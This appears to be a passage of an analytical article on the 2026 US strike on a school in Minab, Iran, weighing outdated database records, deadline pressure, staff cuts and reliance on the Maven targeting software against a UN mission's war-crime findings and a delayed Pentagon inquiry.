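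The Minab site then went through the usual reviews, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. If each reviewer started from the same database entry, their agreement added little evidence that the entry was correct, even though the target formally had several human checks.

Some staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials couldn't explain why. This is a form of automation bias, since people could take the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility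 for the data, but said that users often develop their own understanding of what a tool does. Palantir has an obvious interest in this argument, but if nobody had asked Maven to check the age of intelligence, its failure to warn wasn't a malfunction. The Pentagon could have prevented the misunderstanding by displaying a notice that the software had not checked how old a record was.

No civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, though such a review might have used other sources. The Pentagon had built up these teams after the Kabul strike of 2021, and they could map a target's civilian surroundings and estimate who would be there. Their reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the teams' staff by about 90 per cent, leaving one person of ten at Central Command. The Minab review didn't happen partly because of these cuts and partly because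 the command had decided not to involve its team in planning.

Target vetting is also optional under American doctrine. In vetting, officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", and Central Command did vet targets before the war. Officials either did not vet the school or vetted it and missed the change. The vetting log would show which.

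### Which change would have prevented the strike

The three explanations offered for the strike are bad data, haste and overreliance on AI. All three were present, so the useful test of each is whether the strike would still have happened if only that factor had been different.

| Single change | Would it have prevented the strike? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects the database entry to "school" | Almost certainly | Planners would not have nominated the building as a naval target |
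| A link carries the 2019 note into the database | Quite possibly | Somebody would still have had to act on the note |
| Staff get another week with the same records | Probably not | Earlier reviewers had years |
| Staff prepare the list without Maven | Probably not | They would have started from the same entry |
| Staff know that Maven doesn't check for old data | Perhaps | They would then have had to check for themselves |
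| A civilian-harm team reviews the site | Perhaps | It might have mapped the school, or trusted the entry |
| Someone compares the site with a current image or public map | Very probably | The school was plainly visible |

Bad data is the best single explanation, because a correct entry would have made every later failure harmless in this case. But it doesn't excuse the people who approved the target. Checking whether a record is still true is a large part of what approval is for, and in February 2026 someone could have made the check described in the last row without repairing the whole database.

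The images may also not have been too old. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the classification unless they compared new satellite photographs with older ones. The New York Times reported, according to Bloomberg, that targeting staff were using images that hadn't been updated in seven years. Such images would date from about 2019, and by then the wall and separate entrances were in place and a commercial satellite had photographed the painted walls and play markings. If the Times is right and the military's pictures were equally clear, they showed the evidence, and people didn't notice it or didn't ask what it meant. An auditor could test this by showing the same pictures to analysts who have never heard of Minab and asking them what the building is.

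The building's entry had survived several reviews since 2019, none of which had to meet a deadline for an attack, so haste explains less than it seems to. Extra time in February would have helped only if staff had used it to consult another source, but the deadline and the staff cuts together may have ruled out that kind of check. If comparing a target with a recent image and a public map takes ten minutes, checking a thousand targets takes 167 hours, which is about two working days for the old team of ten and 21 for the one person who was left. The ten minutes is a guess, and some targets would need far longer, but a first check for signs of a school takes much less work than the year-long renewal of the North Korean files.

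Nothing reported shows that AI chose the school by itself. The wrong classification was older than the planning for this war, and people loaded it into Maven. The officials told Bloomberg that the site "emerged" as a recommended target for the first day, which could mean that a planner put it there, that the software ranked it highly, or both. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If software moved the site up the list, that may be part of why the school was hit on the first morning, before anyone had time to find the mistake. To find out, an auditor would need the site's rank at each stage and a record of who or what changed it.

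Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. That is fair for the database error, but human and AI causes are hard to separate when people rely on a program for a task it was not set up to do. The wrong entry would still have been there without Maven, but someone might have checked it if staff had been told plainly what Maven did not do.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that search the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but the account includes no numbers. The Pentagon could run the new functions on the records as they stood on 27 February and see whether they flag the school. It should also count how many of the other thousand targets they flag, and how many of those warnings are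 right. If the tool flags half the list, staff with a few days to finish will probably learn to dismiss its warnings. And if it searches only the sources already connected to Maven, it will miss a note stored in an unconnected tool.

### The UN mission's findings

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission is a group of independent experts, not a court. It interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and videos, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. It found that the school had been operating since 2016 and had a sign, murals and a playground that anyone could have identified from public sources. The Associated Press adds that the mission considered the building the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile aimed at the naval compound.

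The mission concluded that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence". In its view, American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked recklessly. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

Strong evidence about the building supports the narrower charge that the United States failed in its duty to verify the target. Human Rights Watch had already made that charge in March in *Iran*, a statement on the use of outdated intelligence. The finding of recklessness is harder to support because it depends on what people knew. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no answer. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, that the mission's report cites the view of civil society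 organisations that outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation. If reviewers were as confident as Bloomberg's officials describe, they may not have been aware of any substantial risk at this building.

Legal writers disagree about how far that matters. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. By contrast, the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of recklessness. It considers the violation so apparent that it is hard to believe the targeting staff did not consciously accept the risk.

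The state of the database could also support a case for recklessness. Officials had known for years that such records could be badly out of date, so a commander who approved a thousand targets from them in days, without new images, may have known that some were probably wrong. A prosecutor would probably still have to connect that general awareness of risk to a particular person and this attack. The record of doubts would be decisive. If someone who approved the strike had seen the 2019 note, or had asked about the building and gone ahead without an answer, the case would be much stronger. If the note never left the analyst's tool, more of the blame falls on whoever left the systems unconnected.

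*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, states that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials cited by Bloomberg instead describe an old classification of the building, not a recent tip about a person. If there was such a tip, an auditor would need to know when it arrived, who supplied it and whether anyone confirmed it, because the strike might have gone ahead even if the database entry had been correct.

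### The unpublished inquiry

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the American inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The investigators submitted their work in April, and officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. Its officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report apparently remained unpublished in early December.

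The anonymous accounts agree on the main facts, but the sources may have reasons to stress the software, the staff cuts or the old database. A published summary with the dates of the images, the vetting record and the time of each approval would let outsiders check those accounts. The Pentagon could release most of this without names or details of its satellites.

Delay also puts evidence at risk. Staff move to new posts, memories fade, and software updates can make it impossible to reconstruct a screen if nobody saved it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military put off a separate intelligence review connected to the strike.

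Congress is considering rules to force the Pentagon to release its final report. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so it could delay the deadline indefinitely. Counting the deadline from the date of the strike would prevent this. Investigators could get an extension if they explain in writing what they still have to find out. The law could also require the command to preserve its logs and screens from the first day, before anyone knows whether the strike was a mistake.
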